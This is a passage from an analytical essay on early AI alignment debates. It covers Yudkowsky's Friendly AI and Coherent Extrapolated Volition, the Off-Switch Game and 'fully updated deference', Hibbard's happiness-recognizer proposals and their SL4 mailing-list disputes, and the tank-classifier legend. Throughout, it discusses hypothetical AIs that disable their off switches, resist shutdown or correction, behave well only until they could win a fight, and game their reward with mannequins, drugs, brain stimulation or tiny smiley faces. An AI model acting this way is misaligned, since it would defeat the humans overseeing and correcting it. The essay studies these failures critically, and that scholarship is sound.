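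The rule eliminates all values if their causes are traced back far enough. The programmers owe their values partly to evolution, and before life began there was nothing on Earth that anyone would call a valid cause. Yudkowsky answered that a rule that eliminates all values also eliminates the reason for applying it. Since he couldn't find a first valid cause, he settled for *renormalization*, in which the AI uses its whole set of moral beliefs to judge each part. He expected an arbitrary belief to stand out, because the AI would distrust any principle that justified itself. He said he was "still slightly shaky" on the details and called his conclusion very tentative.

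Renormalization can catch an error that conflicts with the AI's other beliefs, but not an error that those beliefs all share. If every programmer has the same prejudice, and it also shaped the standards the AI learned from them, the AI may examine the prejudice and approve of it.

### Whether anyone could predict the result

In May 2002 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, objected on the SL4 list that predicting the stability of a complex system from first principles is very hard, and that people's intuitions about it are very probably wrong. Yudkowsky quoted the message in his reply, *Re: supergoal stability*. Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather, whose stability was a popular subject of informal arguments until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. He suspected that the real study of goal systems would begin only when researchers could experiment with AIs about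 as intelligent as chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong way to look at a mind that makes choices. Anyone who saw self-improvement as random drift would overlook whatever made it more than drift, and so couldn't build a Friendly AI. If the designers succeeded, an observer would see "a mind that understands philosophy and is trying to improve itself", whereas seeing only a complicated dynamical system would mean the designers had failed. He also warned against treating the AI as a human under orders, since a designer can't count on any human behaviour appearing by itself.

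This reply describes what success would look like, but Goertzel had asked how anyone could know beforehand that they would succeed. A mind that makes choices can still develop in ways its designers didn't predict. Goertzel's proposal also had a weakness, at least for anyone who expected a hard takeoff. Researchers might learn little from experiments on a chimpanzee-level AI that would apply to one that became superhuman a few weeks later.

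### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

To correct for a prejudice shared by all the programmers, CFAI proposed basing the AI's values on humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky imagined superimposing every person's inborn motives, leaving out individual beliefs and personality. Selfish motives would mostly cancel out because each favours a different person, while altruistic motives would add up like the light in a laser. He regarded the result as the final standard of Friendliness.

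Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) replaced that standard in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which he described as an update to the part of the theory that says what Friendliness is. The new standard was what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky called his *volition*. An AI would have to model how people's wishes might change over years of learning and growing up, and act only where those wishes agreed.

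A strong, settled preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this wouldn't be a simple majority vote. Preventing something would also take less agreement than making it happen, because a distant prediction of what people will want is a better reason for caution than for action.

Yudkowsky complained that everyone else's plans for AI morality provided no way out if the programmers were wrong. His own plan was an *initial dynamic*, a first procedure for working out what procedure humanity would prefer, which could then replace itself or shut down. The programmers would still have to make the first procedure good enough to work this out. They might keep an off switch, or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome, but they could not steer the result.

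Yudkowsky applied this restriction to his own moral views. He thought it possible that most of extrapolated humanity would turn out selfish and vote to exclude the rest, but he refused to add a bill of rights to prevent it. He wrote that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three of them wrong. His position is consistent, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on how the programmers define "knew more" and "the people we wished we were".

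Yudkowsky recalled that when he began working on the problem, he avoided the question of what Friendliness contains and focused on structure instead, which is a fair description of CFAI. He wrote that his younger self "didn't get the theory right on his first try, not even close", though he could see the foundations of the new model in that early work. He also called the new essay obsolete two days after writing it.

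The essay doesn't explain how to build any of this, so it left the structural problems of 2001 unsolved. But Yudkowsky called keeping a goal fixed in a self-modifying AI "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", which suggests that Goertzel hadn't persuaded him. He thought designing a framework that didn't wipe out humanity was much harder.

### The Off-Switch Game

An off switch protects people only if the AI leaves it working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when a robot would leave its switch working if it wants to help a person but is unsure what she wants. The robot is considering an action worth U to her, where U may be negative. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for her decision. She knows U and, if she is rational, allows the action when U is zero or more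 and switches the robot off when U is negative.

To the robot, the three choices are worth:

- acting at once: E[U]
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

E stands for the average over all the values the robot thinks U might have. The larger of U and zero is never less than U or zero, so waiting is never the worse choice. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This theorem formalizes the argument for asking that appears in external reference semantics.

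The advantage of asking first can be very small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. The robot thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 90% chance that she will agree, and the booking is then worth 45 on average. A refusal is worth 0, so asking is worth 40.5 on average, half a point more than booking without asking.

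The theorem also requires a person who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot which is certain what she wants will defer to her only if she is perfectly rational. They gave the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. They also found that designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then becomes useless. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a similar result in a model where the person must communicate her preferences. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If she isn't, it will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants, and even then it may disable it.

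### When asking is worth nothing

Suppose an AI is 99% sure of X and consults a programmer who is right 90% of the time. The programmer says "not X". The AI started with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of X, and that answer is nine times as likely if X is false, so the odds fall to 99 to 9, or 11 to 1. The AI is still 91.7% sure of X. If the programmer had said "X", it would have been 99.9% sure. The AI chooses X either way, so asking doesn't improve its decision, and if asking takes any time, it does better not to ask. If it obeyed the programmer, its chance of being right would fall from 99% to 90%.

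More programmers would help if their mistakes are independent. If two of them say "not X", the AI still assigns X a probability of 55%, but if three say so, the probability falls to 12% and the AI rejects X. Consulting all three raises its chance of choosing correctly from 99% to about 99.6%. If they all learned the same wrong idea from the same teacher, the second and third answers add no information.

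These figures apply only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and often they aren't, as with the Midwest in the fourth dialogue. Suppose that acting on X when it is false does 50 times as much harm as holding back when it is true. At 99 to 1, the AI would act if it didn't ask. If the programmer said "not X", the odds would fall to 11 to 1 and the AI would stop. The programmer's answer matters whenever the harm is between 11 and 891 times as great. Above 891 times, the AI would hold back even if the programmer said "X". An AI that is more reliable than its programmers can therefore still have good reason to consult them about dangerous actions.

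In the hotel example, the limit on human error is much stricter than 10%. Let e be the chance that Alice gives the wrong answer, whatever her real preference. Asking and then obeying her is worth

40.5 − 41e

which falls below 40 once e passes about 1.2%. A robot that is 90% sure will then book the hotel without asking. Nor would it help to hear her answer and then decide, because above the same limit a "no" isn't strong enough evidence to stop the robot from booking. Neth points out that a bad telephone line could cause such errors, but so could lying or self-deception, which are harder to fix. An AI that ignored these possibilities would be a poor judge of people.

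Neth also objects that an AI may have reason to avoid learning. The theorem assumes that the robot maximises average value and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Designers might prefer an AI that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such an AI can sometimes do better by its own standard if it avoids information that might mislead it. In many problems, exact updating also takes more computation than a real machine can do, and a machine that accounts for this can't be certain that it will update correctly. These objections show that deference isn't guaranteed, but not how often real machines would refuse to defer, which depends on their design and the decision they face.

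### Fully updated deference

Even if people never made a mistake, an AI that learns from them might eventually have nothing left to learn. *Problem of fully updated deference*, which describes the problem as it stood in 2017, makes this the main objection to controlling an AI through its uncertainty about its goals. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this objection as a response by Yudkowsky's institute to Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind *The Off-Switch Game*, and his group at Berkeley.

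Suppose an AI thinks its true goal is one of three, and believes that people know which. It has begun to pursue one of them when it sees the programmers approach the shutdown button. Supporters of the scheme hope the AI will conclude that it picked the wrong goal, and that people will pursue the right one once it is off. But the AI can also stay on, treat the programmers' approach as evidence that it picked the wrong goal, and keep observing people until it knows which of the other two is right. It can then pursue that goal itself, probably better than people could. If it foresees this, it has a reason to avoid being shut down now.

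*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this an important limitation. They wrote that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

The obvious patches fail. Making the AI believe that it can't learn its goal by watching people removes its reason to defer, because it deferred only because it thought people's actions reflected the right goal. If no evidence can settle which goal is right, the AI will average over the remaining possibilities and act as if it had a single fixed goal.

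The objection matters most when the AI's method of learning is wrong. If the method leads to what people actually value, the AI will no longer need correction by the time it stops deferring, and *Problem of fully updated deference* accepts that this would solve most of the problem. If the method leads to a different goal, the AI will resist correction when people need to correct it. It will also resist changes to the method, because by its present standard a different method would lead it to the wrong goal. In Astral Codex Ten's example, an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. It has reason to ask people about the colour, but not about whether they want paperclips.

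*Updated deference is not a strong argument*, a post on the Alignment Forum, replies that the objection shouldn't count heavily against building AIs that are uncertain about their goals. It points out that the original article contains many informal arguments but only one worked example. The post doesn't claim that the approach will succeed, and accepts that it may have other, unsolvable problems.

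Yudkowsky described part of the problem in 2001 as the Bayesian Boundary. He added causal validity semantics so that an AI beyond this boundary could still question its whole goal system. *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a need for much the same ability. The AI would have to believe that its reasoning about its goals will reach the wrong answer, even after allowing for that possibility, and that people's attempts to shut it down are evidence of this. The article suggests some research directions but leaves the problem open.

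## Bill Hibbard's plan to train machines on human happiness

Bill Hibbard agreed with Yudkowsky that machines far more intelligent than people would be dangerous, and that written rules would not make them safe. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could work out what Friendliness is and keep revising its answer. Hibbard proposed the much more direct remedy of rewarding the machine for making people happy and letting it learn the rest.

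Hibbard was a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the main author of Vis5D, a program that animates weather forecasts and other data in 3D. He set out his plan in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column for *Computer Graphics*. The column followed a popular conference talk on intelligent machines by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected them in about 30 years. Hibbard expected them within about 100. His column summarised a book he was drafting online as *Götterdämmerung*, which was published in 2002 as *Super-Intelligent Machines*.

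Hibbard imagined a machine running on the servers behind every important manufactured object and talking to billions of people at once. It would understand all their thoughts and dealings with one another in a single thought. He expected one or a few such minds to dominate, because a network becomes more valuable as more people join it.

### From faces to values

Hibbard began with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey human orders. He objected that laws are always ambiguous, which is why human societies need judges. He compared controlling a machine by laws to building intelligence out of a long list of rules, which AI researchers had tried without success. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

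He took his alternative from biology. Animals repeat behaviour that leads to food and avoid behaviour that leads to pain. In *reinforcement learning*, the machine version of this, a program tries various actions, receives a numerical reward, and comes to prefer the actions that earn more. Hibbard called whatever determines the reward the machine's values, or its emotions. His plan for setting them had two steps:

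1. Build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Hard-wire what they have learned into more intelligent machines as their innate values, so that human happiness rewards them and human unhappiness punishes them.

The simple machine becomes a *happiness recognizer*, whose output serves as the intelligent machine's reward. Hibbard also wanted the intelligent machine to predict people's future happiness, much as investors' programs predict prices, and to count the predictions as part of its reward. He suggested adding other measures, such as health and wealth. He described the result as unconditional love for all humans.

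Hibbard saw that a machine rewarded for maximising average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people to raise the average. He preferred the model of a mother, who values each child and gives her attention where it is needed. Love also tends to include a wish for the other person's company, and a machine with that wish might force itself on people, so he suggested rewarding it when people want to be with it. He ruled out any reward for the machine's own interests, since people wouldn't understand its thoughts well enough to resolve conflicts between its interests and theirs.

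Learned values avoid one difficulty with rules. Hardly anyone could write down what makes a voice sound happy, but most people could sort recordings into happy and unhappy ones, and a program can learn from the sorted examples. But the 2001 plan then freezes the trained recognizer. If the recognizer has a fault, the machine has no incentive to have it repaired, because its reward is whatever the recognizer puts out. Yudkowsky's AI in the first dialogue had the same defect when it treated its goals as correct by definition.

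### The critique of the Singularity Institute

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, made four complaints on 9 May 2003:

- The guidelines ignored politics. Rich companies and governments would own the most powerful AIs and would give them values such as profit or military victory, unless a public movement forced them to do otherwise.
- The guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so those same organisations could define them to suit themselves.
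- CFAI defined Friendliness in a way that only a superintelligence could work out, and didn't say what values would guide the AI's learning until then.
- CFAI treated intelligence as Bayesian reasoning, which Hibbard thought insufficient without sensory experience and reinforcement learning.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, and later messages kept that subject line. He thought the main danger was an accident, in which somebody got the definitions wrong and built a machine that didn't do what they expected. He argued that few people want to destroy the world, and that anyone who knew how to give an AI any chosen values could just as easily give it values that represented humanity fairly. He doubted that regulation could prevent such an accident, because he couldn't write guidelines that would protect a researcher who didn't understand the problem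 well enough to write them.

Yudkowsky conceded much of the second and third complaints. He called CFAI "confessedly incomplete" and agreed that the theory wouldn't be finished until it specified how to teach the AI. A finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information reaching the AI's senses, and computations it knows how to perform. (When he replaced CFAI's standard of Friendliness with Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, accepted that the undefined words had gone but complained that the new theory still discounted politics.)

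Hibbard answered on 11 May that the Singularity Institute was trying to control the AI's thoughts when it should have been setting the AI's values. He thought designers could only make an AI's reasoning accurate and efficient. He wanted its values to start from simple measures of human happiness and become richer through learning. He compared this to a baby, who first loves its mother because of touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds, and then connects those simple values to many others as it learns about her and the world. Hibbard claimed that this "will happen in any truly intelligent AI".

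Another list member, Durant Schoon (2003), asked on 14 May why it would happen, and why in the right way. He warned that an AI with Hibbard's values might invade everyone with "bliss-bots", tiny machines that alter the brain's chemistry. He also thought happiness was an odd goal, since he saw it as a signal that somebody had achieved a goal.

Hibbard replied on 16 May that happiness signals success in a person's brain, and that the machine's goal is to notice that signal. This would keep humans "in the loop", so the machine's values would change as people's values changed. Bliss-bots didn't worry him because drugs make people happy only for a short time, and an intelligent machine would learn this. He also argued that values can come only from other values. An AI needs some standard to judge whether its values are good, so its designers have to give it some values to start with.

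This last argument is strong, and Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty when he looked for a first valid cause. Hibbard's answer to Schoon's question is much weaker. He equated the enrichment of simple values with the creation of subgoals in the Singularity Institute's analysis. In that analysis, an AI drops a subgoal as soon as it finds a better way to reach the supergoal. If the machine values friendship and family life only because they produce smiles, it will abandon them when it finds a better source of smiles. A child who loves its mother doesn't usually treat her this way, so either the child's new values have become more than subgoals or the child had other values from the start.

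### Quintillions of mannequins

The argument then returned to regulation. Goertzel suggested that the question depended mostly on how fast AI would improve, since people would have time for inspections and laws only if the takeoff was slow. Hibbard agreed on 26 May that timing mattered. He expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the explosive growth that Yudkowsky feared, because machines would need a lot of experience to use their intelligence well.

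Hibbard also explained why he chose happiness over a grander value, such as altruism towards all beings. He argued that a machine can't reason intelligently about horses until it has connected the word "horse" to the sight, sound, smell and feel of one. The same is true of "altruism", but the machine needs values before it has learned enough to understand that word. Programs could soon detect happiness in a face or voice, so a machine could have that value from the start. He also feared that a machine with values broader than human welfare might decide to sacrifice humanity to them.

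Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, specific enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. Hibbard offered a draft on 29 May. It covered any machine that learns and can perform at least a set number of mathematical operations per second, perhaps 10¹⁵. The machine's only initial source of reward would have to be human happiness, as measured by a program that experts on human behaviour had trained on faces, voices and body language. To enforce this, the government might run its own project on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb programme, or put inspectors inside licensed private projects. Powerful chips might shut down if someone connected too many of them without a certificate. Hibbard said he had no experience of regulation and expected professionals to improve the draft.

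Yudkowsky replied about an hour and a half later. He objected that a euphoria drug, which he called "euphoride", would satisfy the draft's definition of happiness, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He said the machine would seem to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried. He called this "a nice, invisible, silent kill". About three years later, in 2006, he made the same objection with tiny molecular smiley faces as his example.

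A machine might make mannequins instead of making people happy because mannequins could earn it more points. Suppose the recognizer awards one point for each perfectly happy face. Six billion happy people would earn the machine six billion points, while a quintillion mannequins (10¹⁸) would earn it about 170 million times as many. Even if the recognizer awarded only a millionth of a point per mannequin, the mannequins would still earn about 170 times as many points as the people. Averaging the scores would stop the machine from making low-scoring mannequins, but mannequins that received full scores would still raise the average.

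Hibbard answered on 30 May that Yudkowsky had described a simple reflex, not an intelligent mind. He argued that intelligence depends on a simulation model of the world, which a mind uses to predict the long-term effects of its behaviour and to work out which actions led to which rewards. An intelligent machine's model would link happiness with family, friends, freedom, exercise and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He gave himself as an example. He loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world never led him to consider giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

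This is a reasonable answer to a machine that takes the nearest reward, but Yudkowsky's machine looks far ahead. It behaves well for years because it predicts that it would lose a fight, and that prediction requires an excellent model of the world. The model predicts what the machine's actions will lead to, but it doesn't change which results earn a reward. If the reward is the recognizer's output, an accurate model will predict that mannequins produce a high output, and a more intelligent machine will discover this sooner.

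Hibbard's feelings for his wife show that a mind can start with simple pleasures and come to care about a person, but not that every intelligent mind will. Hibbard later listed sympathy, gratitude, guilt and shame among the social values that people evolved, while his draft regulation allowed machines only one value.

Hibbard was right, however, that Yudkowsky's argument works against any value defined by what a machine can sense. He added that the institute avoided the argument only by leaving its supergoal undefined, which gave a loophole to anyone who wanted one. Yudkowsky had already admitted that a finished theory must refer to the AI's senses, so he would have to deal with the problem eventually. His partial answer was external reference semantics, under which a mannequin's smile stops counting as evidence once the AI has identified its source. Hibbard's machine can't dismiss the smile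 this way, because its goal is the signal it detects.

Neither man changed his position much. Yudkowsky wrote that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design as "invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that prohibiting reinforcement learning would achieve safety by eliminating intelligence.

### Letting people train the recognizer

Hibbard changed the design the following year. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, a paper for a 2004 symposium, he no longer wanted to freeze the recognizer. He thought a fixed recognizer would be less safe in a changing world, especially once intelligent machines began to change it.

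The new design had two layers that both kept learning. The first learned to recognise humans and their happiness, and was rewarded by agreement from the people it currently recognised as human. The second learned how to act in the world, and was rewarded for happiness as the first layer currently recognised it. Hibbard compared this to the way people keep learning to read one another's expressions.

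The revision deals with a recognizer that goes out of date. If people start replacing parts of their bodies with machinery, or expressing happiness in ways that nobody did in 2004, a frozen recognizer might stop counting them, while the two-layer version could learn from their protests. The revision also lets people say that a mannequin is not a person, but only if someone asks them in time.

But only the people the first layer already recognises can correct it. If it drops a group by mistake, that group loses its say in whether the machine should have dropped it. Any mannequins it wrongly accepts can also vote on corrections, so under a simple majority, 101 mannequins built to nod would be enough to outvote a hundred people.

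Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, saw no important difference between the two versions. He suggested that the machine might make tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" This isn't quite fair to the design, because agreement rewards only the first layer. The second layer, which controls what the machine does in the world, is rewarded only by happiness, so it would gain nothing directly from the speakers. It could still gain indirectly if they taught the first layer to accept something easy to produce as happiness.

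Hibbard didn't specify whether the machine would score the future by its later recognizer or its present one. Using the later one would reward tampering with the recognizer, while using the present one would reward resisting correction. Yudkowsky had described the same dilemma for weights that are only called probabilities.

### Long-term happiness and the least happy person

The 2004 paper also changed the reward in three ways. The machine would give heavy weight to long-term happiness, count unhappiness more strongly than happiness, and keep counting people after they died, giving them the lowest possible score. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) developed all three changes.

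The first answered the objection that the machine would drug people. Hibbard cited the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who held that people who chase immediate pleasure don't find happiness, while people with a purpose beyond their own pleasure do. The machine should therefore look for long-term life satisfaction. In reinforcement learning, a *discount rate* controls how much less a reward counts the later it comes. Suppose a drug gives someone 10 units of happiness today and takes away 1 unit on each of the next 100 days. A machine that halves the value of each successive day scores the drug at about +9 and gives it to the person. A machine that reduces the value by only 1% a day scores it at about −53 and withholds it. A low discount rate therefore answers Schoon's bliss-bots, and Yudkowsky's euphoride too, as long as the effects wear off.

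Hibbard then had to combine the happiness of different people. He borrowed a principle from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people would want to make the worst-off as well off as possible if they didn't know their own position in society. The machine should likewise try to raise the happiness of the least happy people. This would protect a minority even if most people wanted to oppress it.

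Suppose three people score 8, 7 and −3 on a scale from −10 to 10, and the machine could let the unhappy one die:

| What the machine maximises | All three alive | Unhappy person dead |
|---|---|---|
| Average happiness of the living | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Average happiness, counting the dead at −10 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Happiness of the least happy living person | −3 | 7 |
| Happiness of the least happy person, counting the dead at −10 | −3 | −10 |

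Counting the dead removes the incentive to kill under both rules. Rawls's principle also removes much of the incentive to make mannequins, because making more of them doesn't make the least happy person any happier, and killing people to make room for them gives the worst possible score. This protection works only while the machine keeps a correct record of who is human and who has died.

The two ideas don't fit together as they stand. Once anyone has died, the lowest score is permanently −10, and nothing the machine does for the living can raise it. Hibbard noticed a similar problem with living people. Someone whom nobody could console might stop the machine from serving anyone else. He hoped that a superintelligence would find no such people, but that hope is harder to extend to the dead. The machine could avoid the problem by considering the next least happy person whenever two plans tie,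 but Hibbard didn't propose that. He thought politics should ultimately settle such questions.

The 2005 paper also addressed when a machine should acquire more computing power. Hibbard's machines needed a second reward, for accurate prediction, to learn a model of the world. To predict better, a machine might take resources that people needed, as in the Riemann Hypothesis case. He therefore wanted it to add computing power only when it predicted a net gain in human happiness. This ranks prediction below happiness, much as Yudkowsky ranked every other aim below Friendliness.

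Critics had said that Hibbard's machines would make huge numbers of smiling dolls. He replied that this objection assumes people can recognise humans and their happiness more accurately than a superintelligent machine could, and he called that assumption absurd. He gave much the same answer when Yudkowsky brought up the smiley faces a year later.

### Switching on the pleasure centres

In June 2006, Hibbard listed six conditions for a fair test of his proposal. The machine would recognise people's emotions as accurately as a person does and keep relearning how to do so. It would count the dead as maximally unhappy, give unhappiness extra weight, and combine people's happiness scores in a way that gave it no reason to change the number of people. It would also understand what makes each person happy over the long term, and how people affect one another's happiness.

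Robin Lee Powell, another member of SL4, replied that the machine would find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006), in *Two draft papers*, pointed him to the 2005 paper, which distinguishes immediate pleasure from life satisfaction. Powell had read every paragraph of it containing the word "happiness" and found nothing that answered his objection. He said that a pleasure centre that stays on forever *is* long-term satisfaction, and that the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead if Hibbard preferred.

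A low discount rate doesn't help here, because the more weight the machine gives to the long term, the more it stands to gain by operating on everyone. Suppose an ordinary good life scores 6 a day and permanent stimulation scores 10. If the machine halves the value of each successive day, the totals are 12 and 20. If it takes off only 1% a day, they are 600 and 1,000.

Hibbard argued that stimulation wouldn't score 10, because most people wouldn't say that somebody in that state was satisfied with life. They expect a satisfied person to be active and to have love, meaningful work and good conversation, and the machine would judge the same way. When Powell said that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the machine's only goal was to make them happy, Hibbard answered that people express happiness partly through what they say and the whole way they live.

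This answer is better than the one about drugs, but it makes happiness a much broader concept. The recognizer now had to judge whole lives, including kinds of life nobody had yet lived, rather than the faces, voices and body language of the 2001 version, which people can label fairly easily. Powell doubted that one reward could ever replace his own "complex, rich moral system". Hibbard thought that a strong concern for everyone's happiness would grow into a moral system through contact with people, though he accepted that the machine might need other motives.

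Continual relearning could also undermine the defence. Before the operation, nearly everyone would tell the machine that permanent stimulation isn't a satisfying life. Afterwards they might all say they had never been more satisfied, and the recognizer would learn from them. The patched AI in Yudkowsky's second dialogue offered its programmer the same bargain.

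## The dispute over tiny molecular smiley faces

In early June 2006, three years after the exchange about mannequins, Yudkowsky sent several mailing lists a draft of a book chapter that made the same objection, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He meant it to replace CFAI as the standard introduction to Friendly AI. The chapter was for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, which Oxford University Press published in 2008.

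Yudkowsky (2006) opened the chapter by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Hardly anyone would knowingly press a button that destroys the world, so he worried more about someone who felt sure the button did something else. He described two ways an AI's builders could make that mistake. In a *philosophical failure*, they build the wrong thing. His example was an AI with orders to introduce communism, or any other political system its programmers favour. They expect the system to make people happier, but the AI's only goal is to introduce it, so the AI has no reason to abandon the system if it makes people miserable. In a *technical failure*, the builders are wrong about what their code does. As an example, he quoted Hibbard's 2001 plan to train a happiness recognizer and hard-wire it into a superintelligence.

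### The tank classifier

Yudkowsky explained technical failure with a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the program gives the right answers. The researchers had 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 photos of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set until it sorted them all correctly, and it then sorted the other half correctly too. But in the Pentagon's tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

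The researchers had kept half their photos back for testing. But "there is a tank" and "it is cloudy" gave the same answer on all 200 photos, so no test on those photos could show which rule the network had learned.

Yudkowsky thought a happiness recognizer could go wrong in the same way. A network that had learned to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones might also classify a tiny drawing of a smiley face as a smile. If a superintelligence had this network hard-wired as its values, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"

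As with the mannequins, the AI would seem to work while its programmers could still change it, because a weak AI can get smiles only by pleasing people.

Yudkowsky expected readers to reply that the AI would surely know what its programmers meant. He answered that the code *is* the AI, so nobody hands it to the AI to check for mistakes and return. Programmers joke about a "Do What I Mean" (DWIM) instruction. Yudkowsky thought somebody might eventually write code that did this, but he considered it a major technical challenge, and Hibbard's plan didn't mention it.

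### Where the tank story came from

In a note to the chapter, Yudkowsky warned that the tank story might be apocryphal and that he had found no first-hand report of it. He kept the note in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a shortened reprint. Neither of his two references settles whether the story is true. One is a web page by Fraser (1998), who also thought it might be apocryphal. The other is a programming tutorial from 2000, in which the network is supposed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones.

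*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story, finds that they differ in almost every detail. Depending on the version, the network detects clouds, shadows, the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed. One man remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network. An early printed version dates from 1992, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart told it as a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus retold it without that word in a book published the same year. *Detecting Tanks*, another search for the source, ruled out a widely used set of images because the Dreyfus version is older.

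In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford did build a simple layered network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough that the Army classified the reports, and he mentioned no failure.

The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later claimed that the story came from him. *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a forum post, quotes an email in which he described a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier. A speaker there showed how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin objected that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might have learned only to tell bright from dim.

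*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* suggests that Fredkin was talking about Kanal's project, and that people retelling the story eventually reported his question as a finding. This is plausible but unproven. Fredkin didn't name the speaker or say that anybody checked his suspicion, and Kanal's group was already removing differences in overall brightness from its images.

The story is therefore worthless as evidence that such failures happen, though it still illustrates how one could. The same essay cites a real measurement from 2011, when Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros took a program that had learned to recognise cars from one collection of photos and tested it on another. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 36%. The loss was serious, but the program had clearly learned something about cars.

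The philosopher Colin Allen, whose comment appears with the 2012 reprint, remembered hearing the tank story more than 25 years earlier and thought that repeating it "hardly enlightens". He also complained that Yudkowsky jumped ahead to a superhuman AI without explaining how anyone would build one. This complaint is fair when applied to the smiley faces, because if an AI gained its powers gradually, programmers might see it counterfeit a few smiles long before it could fill a galaxy with them.

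### The letters of June 2006

Hibbard replied to the draft on 5 June. He objected that he had never proposed a network like the Army's, so Yudkowsky was describing the failure of someone else's idea. He also argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, which would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smiley faces. Finally, he said the chapter attacked an idea he had given up, since in 2004 he had replaced the hard-wired recognizer with one that keeps learning from people.

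Yudkowsky answered the next day. He said that the book's editors had asked him to quote named people, and that Hibbard had published the idea in a journal, while others had made the same mistake only in conversation or in hurried emails. He would have liked to use AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning machine, because Hutter had specified it so exactly that he couldn't escape a criticism by saying that it would work differently. But AIXI would have taken too long to explain. Yudkowsky promised to add a footnote linking to any rebuttal Hibbard wrote.

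Yudkowsky rejected the complaint about the network. He said the tank story illustrates a general problem with *supervised learning*, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, and that Hibbard hadn't described any algorithm that avoids this problem. A network the size of a galaxy would also have learned to detect clouds if the Army had trained it on the same photos. That result looks stupid only to someone who knows what the programmers wanted. Yudkowsky admitted that he had spent some years making the same mistake, judging how stupid something was by how far it was from his own goals.

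Yudkowsky also explained why more training wouldn't necessarily help. A young AI can't cover the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to teach it that they don't count as smiles. Once it can make them, people's "frantic frowns" will be far too few to outweigh them. Hibbard took a better implementation for granted, and Yudkowsky replied that he could just as well claim that Friendly AI requires only a computer program and leave the choice of program as a detail.

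Part of this goes too far, because programmers can draw molecular smiley faces, label them "not a smile", and add them to the training examples before the AI ever builds one. Hibbard was right that this mistake is easy to prevent, but it is much harder to prevent mistakes that nobody has thought of.

In his next message, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was claiming that reinforcement learning couldn't produce intelligence, or that it could produce intelligence but not friendliness. The smiley-face scenario seemed to Hibbard to mix the two claims, because the machine was brilliant in general but absurdly stupid at recognising people. Hibbard also said that he now repudiated hard-wired values, though he wasn't certain they would fail. He suggested that a superintelligence might realise that people would be happier if they could change their physical form and still count as human, and might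 alter itself to allow this. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was only imagining what he would do in the machine's place.

### Telling things apart and sorting them

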